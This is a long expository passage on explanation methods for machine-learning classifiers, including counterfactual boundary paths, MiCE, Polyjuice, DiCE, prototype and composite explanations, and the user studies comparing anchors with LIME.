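The decoded images, each with the classifier's confidence, form a path across the boundary. Joshi and colleagues started one path at a handwritten 5 and aimed for a 7. The classifier's label changed from 5 to 8 and then to 7, although the images in between already looked like a 7 to a person. The last image alone would not have shown this tendency towards 8.

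Joshi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in two classifiers that labelled faces as black-haired or blond. The first was trained on all the available faces with either hair colour, the second only on black-haired men and blond women. They moved each face across the decision boundary and used a separate classifier to label the person's gender before and after. The gender label changed for 17% of faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second. For blond women, it changed for 5% with the first and 50% with the second, which is good evidence that the second classifier had mixed up hair colour with gender.

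For black-haired men, the judged gender changed in 46% of cases even with the first classifier. Some of these changes may come from the generator, which would tend to turn a blond face into a woman's if most blond people in its training photographs were women. Joshi and colleagues list their reliance on the generator as a limitation.

Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018), in *ExplainGAN*, trained a network to move an image across the decision boundary in one step. Given an image, the network produces a transformed image of the opposite class and a mask that marks the pixels to change. The final image uses the transformed pixels inside the mask and the original pixels everywhere else. Training rewards the network when the classifier assigns this blended image to the opposite class, and penalises it when the mask is too large or scattered. For a classifier that detected glasses, the mask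 was roughly the shape of the glasses. For one that told apart two standard ultrasound views of the heart, the changes centred on the right ventricle.

ExplainGAN gives only the two ends of a path, although Hase and Bansal describe both methods as producing paths. A later image method, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, produces a series of images in which the classifier's probability moves gradually from the original class to the opposite one.

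### The algorithm for text and tables

A latent code can change by any small amount, but there is nothing halfway between two words. Hase and Bansal knew of no method of this kind for ordinary text and table classifiers, so they wrote a simple one based on sampling:

1. Draw 10,000 altered versions of the input from a perturbation distribution.
2. Keep the versions that receive the opposite prediction.
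3. From these, choose the one with the fewest changed words or columns as the endpoint. Break ties with a second measure of distance.
4. Go back to the original and apply the endpoint's edits one at a time. At each step, try every remaining edit and apply the one that changes the evidence margin least.
5. Show the original input, each step and the margin at each step. If the path has more than four steps, show only the last four.

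The algorithm chooses the endpoint first and then constructs the path, whereas in xGEMs the endpoint is wherever the path first reaches the target label.

The distance in step 3 between the original x and an altered version x′ is

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ] + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

The first term counts the words or columns that differ. The second is the squared Euclidean distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Hase and Bansal state that the second term is so small that it only breaks ties.

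The paper describes only one perturbation scheme for each kind of data, so the paths seem to use the same edits as the test items. A record gets one to three random column changes, and a review gets no more than five word swaps where possible. The replacement words come from GloVe, a widely used word-embedding space, with preference given to the most similar ones. Each word is less likely to change in a longer sentence, and only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and adpositions (mostly prepositions) can change.

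These choices limit what a path can show. A path for a table has at most three edits, so it always fits on the screen. A text path with five edits loses its first step, which is usually minor. The larger restriction is that every text edit swaps one word for another. The algorithm can't insert "not", delete a phrase or replace "but", even where that would be the most natural way to reverse a review's meaning.

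### A worked example

The following review and all its numbers are invented. A model labels "A charming, lively film with a strong cast" positive, with an evidence margin of +2.0. The endpoint has three edits, and their effects on the margin simply add up: −0.2 for "cast" → "crew", −0.7 for "lively" → "busy" and −1.8 for "charming" → "silly". The algorithm applies the smallest change first:

| Step | Edit | Evidence margin | Probability of "positive" |
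|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +2.0 | 88% |
| 1 | "cast" → "crew" | +1.8 | 86% |
| 2 | "lively" → "busy" | +1.1 | 75% |
| 3 | "charming" → "silly" | −0.7 | 33% |

(The last column assumes that the scores are raw network outputs, for which the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).)

The decisive edit comes last because of the ordering rule. If the algorithm applied the largest change first, the margins would be +0.2, −0.5 and −0.7, and the prediction would flip when "lively" is changed to "busy". A reader would then probably blame a different word, even though the model and the edits are the same.

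The last edit is not sufficient by itself either, because changing only "charming" to "silly" leaves the margin at +0.2 and the model still classifies the review as positive. A reader who sees the whole path can work this out if the edits' effects are additive, but the composite explanation shows only the last step.

In a neural network, the effects of separate edits often don't add up. Suppose that one edit alone lowers a margin of 2.0 to 1.9, another alone lowers it to 1.8, and both together lower it to −1.0. If the algorithm applies the first edit first, the margins along the path are 1.9 and −1.0. The second edit then appears to lower the margin by 2.9, although alone it lowers it by only 0.2. The path attributes the whole joint effect to whichever edit comes last.

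### Shorter crossings that the sample misses

The edit from "cast" to "crew" in the worked example is unnecessary. The other two edits alone bring the margin to −0.5, which is enough to cross the boundary. The algorithm would have selected that two-edit version over this one, but it was not among the 10,000 versions drawn.

Suppose a table has 12 columns with ten possible values in each, and a third of the draws change one column, a third change two and a third change three. There are 108 ways to change one column, so each turns up about 31 times and the sample almost certainly includes them all. There are 5,346 ways to change two columns, and the sample has about a 54% chance of missing any particular one. For three columns, that chance is 98%. The search is therefore reliable when changing one column is enough to cross the boundary. When it takes two or more, the search works well only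 if many different combinations cross it. A sentence usually has many more possible replacements than this table, so the search is more likely to miss a particular combination in text.

If the margin changes sign before the last step of a path, the search has missed a crossing with fewer edits, because that earlier step already changes the prediction. But the margin can also keep its sign until the last step when the endpoint isn't the nearest crossing, as it does in the worked example. Querying the model on every smaller combination of the edits would take little compute, since five edits have only 30. This would remove any unnecessary edits from the path, but it wouldn't find a shorter path that uses different words.

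Hase and Bansal describe the tie-breaking rule in two inconsistent ways. Their main text measures the distance between latent representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for an input before it scores the classes. This breaks ties in favour of the endpoint that the network represents most like the original input. The formula in their appendix instead uses f, which they define as the classifier. Using the classifier's outputs breaks ties in favour of the endpoint whose scores have moved least, which tends to be one that has only just crossed the boundary.

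The difference also affects where the method can be used. Hase and Bansal write that it works with arbitrary black-box models, which a user can query but not inspect. That is true if the rule uses outputs, but using latent representations requires access to the network's internals.

If f is a pair of class probabilities, the second term can outweigh a difference in the number of edits. Suppose the original is 95% positive. A version with two edits and a 1% probability of "positive" has a distance of 2 + 2 × 0.94², or about 3.8. A version with three edits and a 45% probability has a distance of 3 + 2 × 0.5², or 3.5, so the method selects the version with more edits. This can't happen if f is a single probability, because the second term then stays below 1. If f is a latent representation, whether it can happen depends on the scale of the numbers in the network.

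Hase and Bansal call the method for text and tables "latent space traversal", which is misleading under either reading. The method searches among edited inputs and uses latent representations at most to break ties, whereas xGEMs moves through a latent space and decodes points from it. On a slide in their talk on the study, Hase and Bansal more accurately describe their method as crossing the boundary "in data space".

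### What a reader can learn from one crossing

One path in the study began with the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model labelled positive. It ended with "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the model labelled negative. The three replacements together flipped the prediction, but it might also have flipped with "bittersweet" still in place, so the path doesn't prove that the positive label depended on that word.

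The path also gives a reader limited help in predicting the model's output for another edited version. The study used "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". Two of its three changes are in the same places as in the path, but use different new words. The path shows how the model responds to a sentence with "sappy" and "unique", so the reader has to guess whether "teary" and "vibrant" have the same effect. The model did label this version negative. Hase and Bansal concede that it is hard to tell whether the two sentences are similar in the ways that affect the model's output. In the talk, they add that individual words are probably not the best units for explanations of text.

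The endpoint is also barely English, since a film can't be "simple in link". The model may have changed its prediction partly because the sentence was so unlike its training data. xGEMs uses a generator to keep its images realistic, but the adaptation to text and tables lacks this safeguard. In tables, random values can produce combinations that no real person has. Odd inputs may be acceptable as test items, but an explanation also has to make sense to its reader. These paths did not clearly help Hase and Bansal's participants predict the models' decisions, and unreadable endpoints may be part of the reason.

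### Later methods for finding small edits

MiCE, short for minimal contrastive editing, uses a language model to write the edits and the classifier's gradients to decide where they go. (A gradient measures how strongly the classifier's score responds to a small change in each word's numerical representation.) Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, first trained T5, a language model that can fill gaps in text, to restore missing passages when told the text's label. To explain a prediction, MiCE then

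1. removes the words to which the classifier is most sensitive,
2. gives T5 the remaining text together with the opposite label and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps,
3. queries the classifier on each result, and
4. repeats this with a larger or smaller share of the words removed, in a binary search for the smallest share that still flips the prediction.

If nothing flips the prediction, MiCE keeps the three most promising versions and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

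On 5,000 film reviews, MiCE flipped every prediction. It changed about 17% of the words in a review, compared with 26% when it removed words at random and 36% when T5 had no special training. The edited reviews were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, which suggests that they were fluent. Multiple-choice questions about a text were harder, with MiCE reaching the desired answer in 92% to 95% of cases and changing about a third of the words. These texts were much longer than the single sentences that Hase and Bansal used. Reviews averaged around 230 tokens (words or parts of words), so an edit of 17% means dozens of changes, too many to show as a four-step path.

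In one of these edits, MiCE changed the rating at the end of a glowing review from "7/10" to "4/10" and left the praise alone, and the classifier's prediction became negative. Ross and colleagues found that, in the smallest edits across the test set, MiCE replaced ratings far more often than their frequency would suggest. The classifier had apparently learned to predict from the score rather than the rest of the review. Hase and Bansal's substitution scheme changes only certain parts of speech and never numbers, so their paths couldn't have exposed this fault.

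MiCE also provides evidence that small edits can move an input across the decision boundary in more than one place. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with edits by people that also flipped the classifier's prediction. The edits were similar in size, with MiCE changing 18% of the words and people changing 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. If quite different edits can flip the same prediction, neither set of words had to be changed to flip it.

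Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits may not be minimal, despite the method's name, because part of an edit might be enough to flip the prediction. The worked example has the same flaw, since "crew" is superfluous. MiCE is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per film review, and it needs access to the classifier's internals to compute gradients.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) produces more natural altered sentences but leaves the user to search for ones that change the model's decision. It uses the language model GPT-2, trained further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. A user can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion or deletion, and mark where in the sentence it should go. A filter discards results that are much less probable under GPT-2 than the original sentence. Crowd workers judged that a native speaker had likely written 78%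 of the edited film-review sentences.

Polyjuice writes these sentences without using the classifier. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that they explain a particular model only after someone queries the model and selects the edits that change its prediction most. Polyjuice could therefore replace the word swaps in step 1 of Hase and Bansal's algorithm, and the endpoint would otherwise be chosen in the same way. Ordering the edits would be harder, because an inserted phrase can't always be split into steps that each produce a complete sentence.

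Wu and colleagues also keep edits that fail to flip a prediction, which a boundary path leaves out. In their example, a classifier labels "It is great for kids" positive and gives the same label when "kids" becomes "no one". An explanation limited to edits that flip the prediction would miss this fault. *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that the training method needs existing pairs of original and edited texts, which many classification tasks lack.

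For tables, the best-known alternative is DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). It returns several altered records instead of one. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the quantity that DiCE minimises when it looks for k records c₁, …, cₖ:

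(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first term is small when the records receive the desired prediction y, and the second is small when they are close to the original x. The third term rewards records that differ from each other, and is the determinant of a table of their pairwise similarities. For two records with a similarity of s, on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 when the records are identical. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms, and a larger λ₂ generally gives more varied records that are further from the original.

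Closeness means something different here than in a boundary path. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes proximity, a small overall change, from sparsity, a change to few features. Hase and Bansal's distance mainly measures sparsity, so moving someone from the youngest age group to the oldest counts as one edit, the same as moving them up one group. DiCE's distance term can account for the size of a change. Its designers also wanted changes to be feasible for the person, who can work more hours, for example, but can't become younger.

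DiCE now has several search procedures. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) lists a genetic algorithm, a method based on a KD-tree (an index for finding nearby points quickly) and a random search that samples features independently. The random search is the most similar to Hase and Bansal's sampling, and it can miss the nearest boundary crossing for the same reason.

A set of altered records helps readers avoid mistaking one way of crossing the boundary for a necessary one. If one record has longer working hours and another has more education, the reader can see that neither change was required. If every record changes the same column, that change is more likely to be necessary, but this isn't proof, because the search may have missed a crossing that leaves the column unchanged.

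## How several explanations are combined into a composite

Hase and Bansal hypothesised that different kinds of explanation, such as anchors, boundary paths and LIME weights, provide complementary information because the methods work in different ways. If so, someone who sees several together should predict the model's decisions better than someone who sees only one. To test this, they combined LIME, an anchor, the last step of a boundary path and a prototype explanation into one composite.

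### The prototype explanation

A prototype explanation shows a known case that the classifier finds similar to the input. It requires a classifier that decides by comparing cases, which Hase and Bansal built by adapting earlier models for images. A neural network g turns each input x into a list of numbers, and each class c has a set P of stored lists, the prototypes. The score of class c is

f(x)_c = max over p in P of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

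The exponential is a Gaussian similarity, which is 1 when two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If a review's squared distance is 0.2 to the nearest positive prototype and 0.9 to the nearest negative one, the scores are 0.82 and 0.41, and the model predicts "positive". Since only the nearest prototype in each class affects the score, the explanation can be short. The review model had 40 prototypes per class, and the Adult model had 20 per class. According to the talk by Hase and Bansal, each prototype equals the representation of one training example, so the display can show a real review instead of a list of numbers.

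The display also shows which features make the input similar to the prototype. To estimate this for a word, the method replaces the word's numerical representation with zeros and measures how much the score drops. A column in a table can't be blank in the same way, so the method compares the score with an average over plausible values:

importance of column j = f(x) − E[ f(x with column j redrawn) ]

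A logistic regression predicts column j from the other columns, which gives the probabilities of the redrawn values. Participants saw the class score, the prototype and up to six features whose importance passed a small threshold.

This measure can understate the effect of an edit. Suppose a married person's record scores 0.80 and would score 0.30 if the person were unmarried. If the regression gives "married" a probability of 50% based on the other columns, the average score is 0.55 and the importance is 0.25. But if another column contains "husband", the regression might give "married" a probability of 95%. The average then rises to 0.775 and the importance falls to 0.025, although changing the marital status would still lower the score by 0.50.

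LIME, anchors and boundary paths explain the predictions of a network called the task model. The prototype method, used alone, explains a different classifier, which Hase and Bansal built by adding a prototype layer on top of the task model's feature layers (all but the last) and training the result. The new classifier was about as accurate as the task model, at 80.6% against 80.9% for reviews and 81.9% against 83.5% for the Adult data, but the two can still make different predictions. If the two text models never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 38% of the reviews. Any comparison between stand-alone prototypes and LIME therefore involves two different classifiers as well as two kinds of explanation.

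### Putting the four parts together

Hase and Bansal made two adjustments for the composite. First, they showed only the last step of the boundary path, which they describe as the set of changes that flips the prediction. This saves space but removes the evidence margins along the path, so participants can no longer see how much each edit contributed.

The second was to freeze the feature layers. The composite's prototype layer uses the task model's representation of each input, and training can't alter that representation. Two reviews therefore count as similar only if the task model represents them similarly, which makes the prototypes more relevant to that model's decisions. But the prototype layer still computes its own class scores, which may favour a different class from the one the task model predicts.

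| Part | What the participant sees | Edited inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with weights, a baseline and a total | Those near the original, with no stated limit |
| Anchor | Conditions that almost always keep the prediction | Those that meet every condition |
| Boundary step | A set of edits that flips the prediction | Only the one shown |
| Prototype | A similar known case, its score and up to six importance scores | No stated range |

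The display is a lot to take in because it can contain eleven feature scores of two kinds. Five are LIME weights, which approximate effects on the class probability, and six come from the prototype and measure effects on similarity to one case. The methods also run separately, and no step checks whether their results repeat or contradict each other.

### A review that none of the explanations settled

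Hase and Bansal discuss one test item on which the explanations failed. The original was the "bittersweet film" review from the previous section, which the model labelled positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and participants had to predict that the model would label it negative.

The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". That word was no longer in the sentence, so the rule didn't apply. A participant who mistook the anchor for a necessary condition would have predicted "negative" and been right, so people can misread a rule and still answer correctly on this kind of test.

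LIME selected five words, including the three that changed. Each weight was below 0.04 in magnitude, and the baseline was 0.91. Without the three changed words, the total would still be above 0.83, so a participant who did the arithmetic correctly would have wrongly predicted "positive". Hase and Bansal suggest that LIME had failed to identify the features necessary for the prediction. It may also matter that LIME for text removes words, whereas this edit introduced new ones, such as "devoid".

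The boundary path ended with the negative "sappy film" sentence, which doesn't show how the model treats "teary" or "vibrant". The prototype was a review that praised a first-time director for working around "his screenplay's sappier elements". No word passed the importance threshold, so participants couldn't tell what the two reviews had in common. Someone who saw both explanations would also find "sappy" in a negative example and "sappier" in a positive one.

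The anchor didn't apply, LIME pointed to the wrong answer, and the other two explanations were compatible with either answer. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 participants answered correctly, about as many as would by guessing, and no method raised accuracy above its level before explanations. In the talk, Hase and Bansal list what remained unclear: whether "bittersweet" was necessary, whether the model treats "vibrant" like "rich", and whether a sentence with the same structure gets the same prediction. Showing all four explanations together wouldn't have answered these questions, because none of them contained the answers.

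### A review where LIME and the prototype helped

The other item Hase and Bansal discuss began with "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labelled positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", which the model also labelled positive. Before seeing explanations, 3 of 6 participants predicted this correctly. Afterwards, 5 of 6 did, counting the LIME and prototype groups together.

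LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which together with the baseline added up to 1.04. The total can exceed 1 because a weighted sum only approximates a probability. The main negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The participants didn't know the weight of its replacement, "bothers", but they could still answer because "bothers" would have to be more than twice as negative as "sucks" to bring the total below 0.5.

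The prototype was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". Like the review, it is a complaint followed by "but" and faint praise. The words "but" and "funny" contributed most to the similarity, and both were still in the edited version.

These explanations were probably easier to use because the edit kept the important positive words. In the "bittersweet" review, the edit replaced the words that LIME and the anchor had picked out. Explanations may therefore be more helpful for recognising that a prediction will stay the same than for recognising that it will change. But two hand-picked examples can't establish this, and the improvement here was two more correct answers.

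### What a better combination would need

Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods must distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones and must show how an example resembles a new input in the ways that affect the decision. Including an anchor and a boundary step in a composite isn't enough to meet the first requirement, because neither proves that a particular word was necessary.

A second number, the share of altered sentences that break the rule but still get the same prediction, could fill part of this gap. In the invented figures for "This movie is not bad", 98% of the altered sentences that keep "not" and "bad" receive a positive prediction, compared with 37% of those that lose at least one of the two words (the average of 40%, 10% and 60%). A reader with both numbers knows that breaking the rule flips the prediction more often than not. Computing the second number only requires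 querying the model on altered sentences that break the rule.

A combination should also state which new inputs each part covers. LIME weights and prototypes come with no such statement.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing pairs of explanations by the mistakes that each one invites. They cite earlier user studies in which lay people read the importance of features into counterfactual explanations, which don't provide it. The second explanation should correct such a mistake, and they give four criteria for choosing it:

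- novelty, meaning that it adds information the first one lacks;
- granularity, meaning that it may give a broader or more detailed view;
- non-redundancy, meaning that it repeats little;
- coherency, meaning that the two share enough context for a reader to connect them.

They recommend pairing feature weights with counterfactuals. In their example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol has the largest weight. The patient might conclude from the weights that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lowering blood pressure and exercising more would change the prediction. From the counterfactual alone, the patient might conclude that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the weights show that cholesterol does.

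Xuan and colleagues consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant together, because both describe the feature values that determine an output. This would count against combining an anchor and a boundary step in one composite. But the rules in their table of explanation types approximate the whole model, whereas an anchor describes the area around one input. An anchor and a counterfactual can also add to each other. In the toy model with three features, a reader can't tell from the anchor "x₁ and x₂ present" whether the prediction would survive the loss of x₁, or from the counterfactual that removes x₁ whether x₁ and x₂ are enough.

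Xuan and colleagues also define measures for comparing pairs of explanations. The information richness H(X) is the amount of intelligible information in explanation X, and the mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share. Adding Y to X gives an information gain of H(Y) − I(X; Y). They want some overlap, because two explanations with nothing in common are hard to connect. They suggest proxies for richness, such as an explanation's length or the number of new concepts, but give no procedure for measuring overlap, so nobody can yet use these formulas to score the 2020 composite. They left user studies of their pairs to future work.

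### Feature weights with surprising counterfactuals

Polyjuice, which introduced a language model for editing sentences, had already paired feature weights with counterfactuals in 2021, using counterfactuals chosen to contradict what a reader would expect from the weights. In one example, a model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. SHAP, which assigns weights to words much as LIME does, gave "friend" a low weight in a question about helping a friend with depression, but replacing "friend" with "woman" flipped the prediction.

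To find such cases, the method compares each word's SHAP weight s with an estimate D of the real effect of changing it:

D = [ s + Σ w · |change in predicted probability| ] / (n + 1)

The sum runs over the n edited versions that change the word, and w is 1 divided by the number of words changed in that version. If a word has a weight of 0.05 and three one-word replacements change the probability by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, then D is 1.85/4, or about 0.46. The gap of 0.41 means the word is much more influential than its weight would indicate. The method picks one word whose D is far above its weight and one whose D is far below it, then shows the most extreme edited version for each.

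In a user study, 13 graduate students with experience of model explanations examined the question model. In each round, they saw an example with its prediction and SHAP weights, and could write up to ten edited versions and see the model's prediction for each. They wrote six on average. They then predicted the model's output for six more versions: two random ones from Polyjuice, two that the selection method picked as surprising, and two that other graduate students wrote to be surprising.

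Participants got 45% of the method's surprising versions wrong, only slightly better than guessing. In their own earlier experiments, 84% of their edited versions had changed words in the top 15% by weight. They also generalised wrongly from what they had tried. One participant saw the prediction flip when "play with" replaced "help", and expected "find" to flip it too.

The developers concluded that showing these counterfactuals would give people information they lacked. That is plausible, but the study measured how often people were wrong about the counterfactuals, and a high error rate is partly expected because they were chosen to contradict the weights. The study didn't show them as explanations and then test people on new inputs, so it doesn't establish whether the pair improves prediction. The result is stronger evidence that people who see feature weights, even with some freedom to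 experiment, still have large gaps in their understanding.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a different addition to SHAP, a written explanation. A judge, possibly a language model rather than a person, predicted whether a model's numerical output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to an influential feature. The judge was right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time with the written explanation as well, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures are well above the 33% expected from random answers, but always answering "higher" would have scored 47%.

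### Two tests of combined explanations

Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, compared groups of participants who saw alterfactual explanations, counterfactual explanations, both together or no explanation. An alterfactual explanation changes the irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the prediction and the distance to the decision boundary the same. Like an anchor, it gives some indication of which features are enough for a prediction, but it uses one altered input instead of a large sample.

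The 113 participants studied an imaginary AI that detected forged documents. It labelled a document forged if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words and the parchment was light or medium. The year of creation never mattered. For a forged document with 40 words on dark parchment, the explanations were

| | Word count | Parchment | Year | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | dark | 150 BC | forged |
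| Alterfactual | 40 | light | 200 AD | forged |
| Counterfactual | 51 | dark | 150 BC | authentic |

People who saw both explanations understood the relevance of the features significantly less well than people who saw only alterfactuals, a large difference of 1.24 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the AI's decisions. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the combination contained too much information.

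The example suggests another possible reason. The alterfactual implies that the parchment is irrelevant, and the counterfactual implies that 51 words make a document authentic. Each explanation is correct for its own input, but someone who combines them would expect a document with 51 words on light parchment to be authentic, and the AI labels it forged. Parchment colour was also the only feature on which the groups' understanding differed significantly.

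The result should be read with some caution because participants had to press a button to see an explanation, and the researchers moved anyone who never pressed it to the group without explanations. The reported statistics imply that only about 45 people remained in the three explanation groups.

*Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a real neural network that classified images as ankle boots or sneakers. Each of 131 participants predicted its label for eight images, half of which it had misclassified. This time the combination led to better predictions than counterfactuals alone (by 0.69 standard deviations) or no explanation (by 0.97), but it did not significantly outperform alterfactuals alone. Participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of explanation.

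This is the more favourable result for combinations, but the explanations appeared alongside the images whose labels participants had to predict. The image generator was trained to make alterfactuals look like real members of the class the network had assigned. If the network had mistaken a sneaker for an ankle boot, the alterfactual would tend to resemble an ankle boot, and a participant could read the answer from it without understanding why the network made the mistake.

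## What the 2018 anchor study measured and found

An anchor covers only inputs that meet its conditions. In their 2018 study, Ribeiro and colleagues let participants decline to predict any item and scored only the predictions they made. Participants did very well with anchors on this measure, but they also declined far more items with anchors than with LIME. Counting the declined items changes which method scores higher on some tasks.

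The measures go back to the 2016 precursor, in which Ribeiro and colleagues named three properties of a good explanation:

- coverage, which is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour;
- precision, which is how accurate those predictions are;
- effort, which is the work of interpreting the explanation or of predicting with it.

The 2018 human study measured perceived coverage (the share of items a participant chose to answer), human precision (the share of those answers that were right), and effort (the number of seconds per prediction).

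### Simulated users

Before testing people, the researchers tested simulated users, programs that apply an explanation to new records. A user of anchors is easy to simulate because the program predicts only when every condition in the anchor holds. For LIME, the researchers had to assume a range over which a user would apply the explanation.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a reader would apply LIME's weights to every record within a fixed distance of the original. Anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage on both tables they used, the Adult data and hospital readmissions. LIME did particularly badly on the hospital table, which has more columns. They attributed this to the distance measure, which works less well as columns are added. They also noted that only experiments with people could show how far readers actually extend a LIME explanation.

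The 2018 simulation used the Adult, re-arrest and lending tables, with three classifiers for each: a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues computed explanations for the validation records and applied each one to the whole test set. They simulated two readers of LIME. The naive reader applied the weights to every record, while the tuned reader answered only when the weighted sum gave a probability above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the tuned reader's precision equalled that of anchors, which let them compare the two on coverage alone.

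| Data and model | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Re-arrest, boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
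| Re-arrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Predictions based on anchors were right 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 66% to 81% for naive LIME, but the naive LIME reader made a prediction in every case. For every 1,000 Adult records given to the neural network, that reader would get about 796 right and 204 wrong. A reader using an anchor would get about 73 right and 3 wrong and leave 924 undecided, so it is hard to say which reader understands the model better.

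The comparison with the tuned reader is fairer and has no clear winner. At equal precision, LIME covered more records in five of the nine rows and anchors in the other four. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that no real person could tune the threshold this way without knowing the model's answers on the test set. The right threshold also ranged from 67% to 91%, often differing widely between models trained on the same table. So LIME's weights contained enough information to match anchors, but a reader would not know when to rely on them.

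The 2018 study also tested the distance threshold used in the 2016 precursor, and it always gave worse results than the probability threshold. This weakens the 2016 finding that anchors were better at every level of coverage, since the simulated reader of LIME used a poor rule for deciding when to answer.

The researchers also simulated readers who saw several explanations. For the boosted trees, they held precision equal and varied the number of explanations shown. With randomly chosen explanations, neither anchors nor LIME clearly covered more records. With explanations selected by submodular pick, anchors covered more than LIME, and ten explanations were enough to cover about half the records.

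### The study with 26 students

The human participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. Each worked through both the Adult and the re-arrest data, with anchors for one table and LIME for the other. The procedure for each table was as follows:

1. Browse ten of the model's predictions without explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for ten random test records.
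3. See one explanation, then predict ten records.
4. See a second explanation, then predict ten records.

The instructions were to predict only when very confident and otherwise to select "I don't know".

The participants then worked with a model that answers questions about photographs. Each participant saw an anchor for one of two photographs and a LIME explanation for the other. They predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing the explanation and 20 after. The researchers limited the model to five possible answers per photograph. The two kinds of explanation were similar in size, with at most five weighted terms for LIME and one to five conditions for an anchor.

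Each cell below gives human precision followed by perceived coverage:

| Explanations seen | Adult | Re-arrest | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% at 79.6% | 83.1% at 63.5% | 61.5% at 39.8% | 68.4% at 30.8% |
| One LIME | 68.3% at 89.2% | 98.1% at 55.4% | 57.5% at 71.5% | 76.3% at 54.2% |
| One anchor | 100.0% at 43.1% | 97.8% at 24.6% | 93.0% at 31.9% | 98.9% at 27.3% |
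| Two LIME | 89.9% at 78.5% | 72.9% at 63.1% | – | – |
| Two anchors | 87.4% at 62.3% | 95.8% at 45.4% | – | – |

After seeing one anchor, participants were right on at least 93% of the items they answered in every task. With one LIME explanation, that figure ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. The best result for anchors was on the Adult data. Without explanations, participants answered 80% of the items and were right on 55% of those, little better than guessing. With an anchor, they answered 43% and made no mistakes.

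Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that participants with LIME or no explanation thought they could answer more often even though they were considerably less precise. This is true of most of the results, but LIME had both higher precision and higher coverage than anchors in two cases. For the re-arrest data after one explanation, LIME was slightly more precise and covered more than twice as many items. The other case was the Adult data after two explanations.

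A second anchor increased perceived coverage on both tabular datasets, but precision on the Adult data fell from 100% to 87.4%. Participants may have started applying the rules to records that didn't meet the conditions. Precision with LIME changed even more after a second explanation. It rose by 22 percentage points on the Adult data and fell by 25 on the re-arrest data, where it was then lower than for participants who saw no explanation.

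Some of this variation is probably noise. An even split would put 13 people in each group and give 130 answers per cell for the tables, which fits the published coverage figures (43.1% is 56 of 130). People would then have answered 32 re-arrest items (24.6%) after one anchor, so a human precision of 97.8% means only one or two mistakes. With groups this small, a difference of a few points between two cells is weak evidence.

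The comparison with no explanation is also less reliable because participants always did that round first, so they had more practice by the later rounds. This doesn't affect the comparison between anchors and LIME, since both came afterwards.

Participants were consistently faster with anchors than with LIME. After one explanation, a prediction on the Adult data took an average of 13 seconds with an anchor and 28.5 with LIME. The times were 14.4 and 24.6 seconds for the re-arrest data, and 5.4 against 8.6 and 3.7 against 11.1 for the photographs. After two explanations, the gap on the Adult data widened, with predictions taking 10.5 seconds with anchors and 37.8 with LIME. Checking an anchor's conditions takes less work than adding up LIME's weights. If these averages include items where participants selected "I don't know", some of the advantage may come from how quickly they could see that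 an anchor didn't apply.

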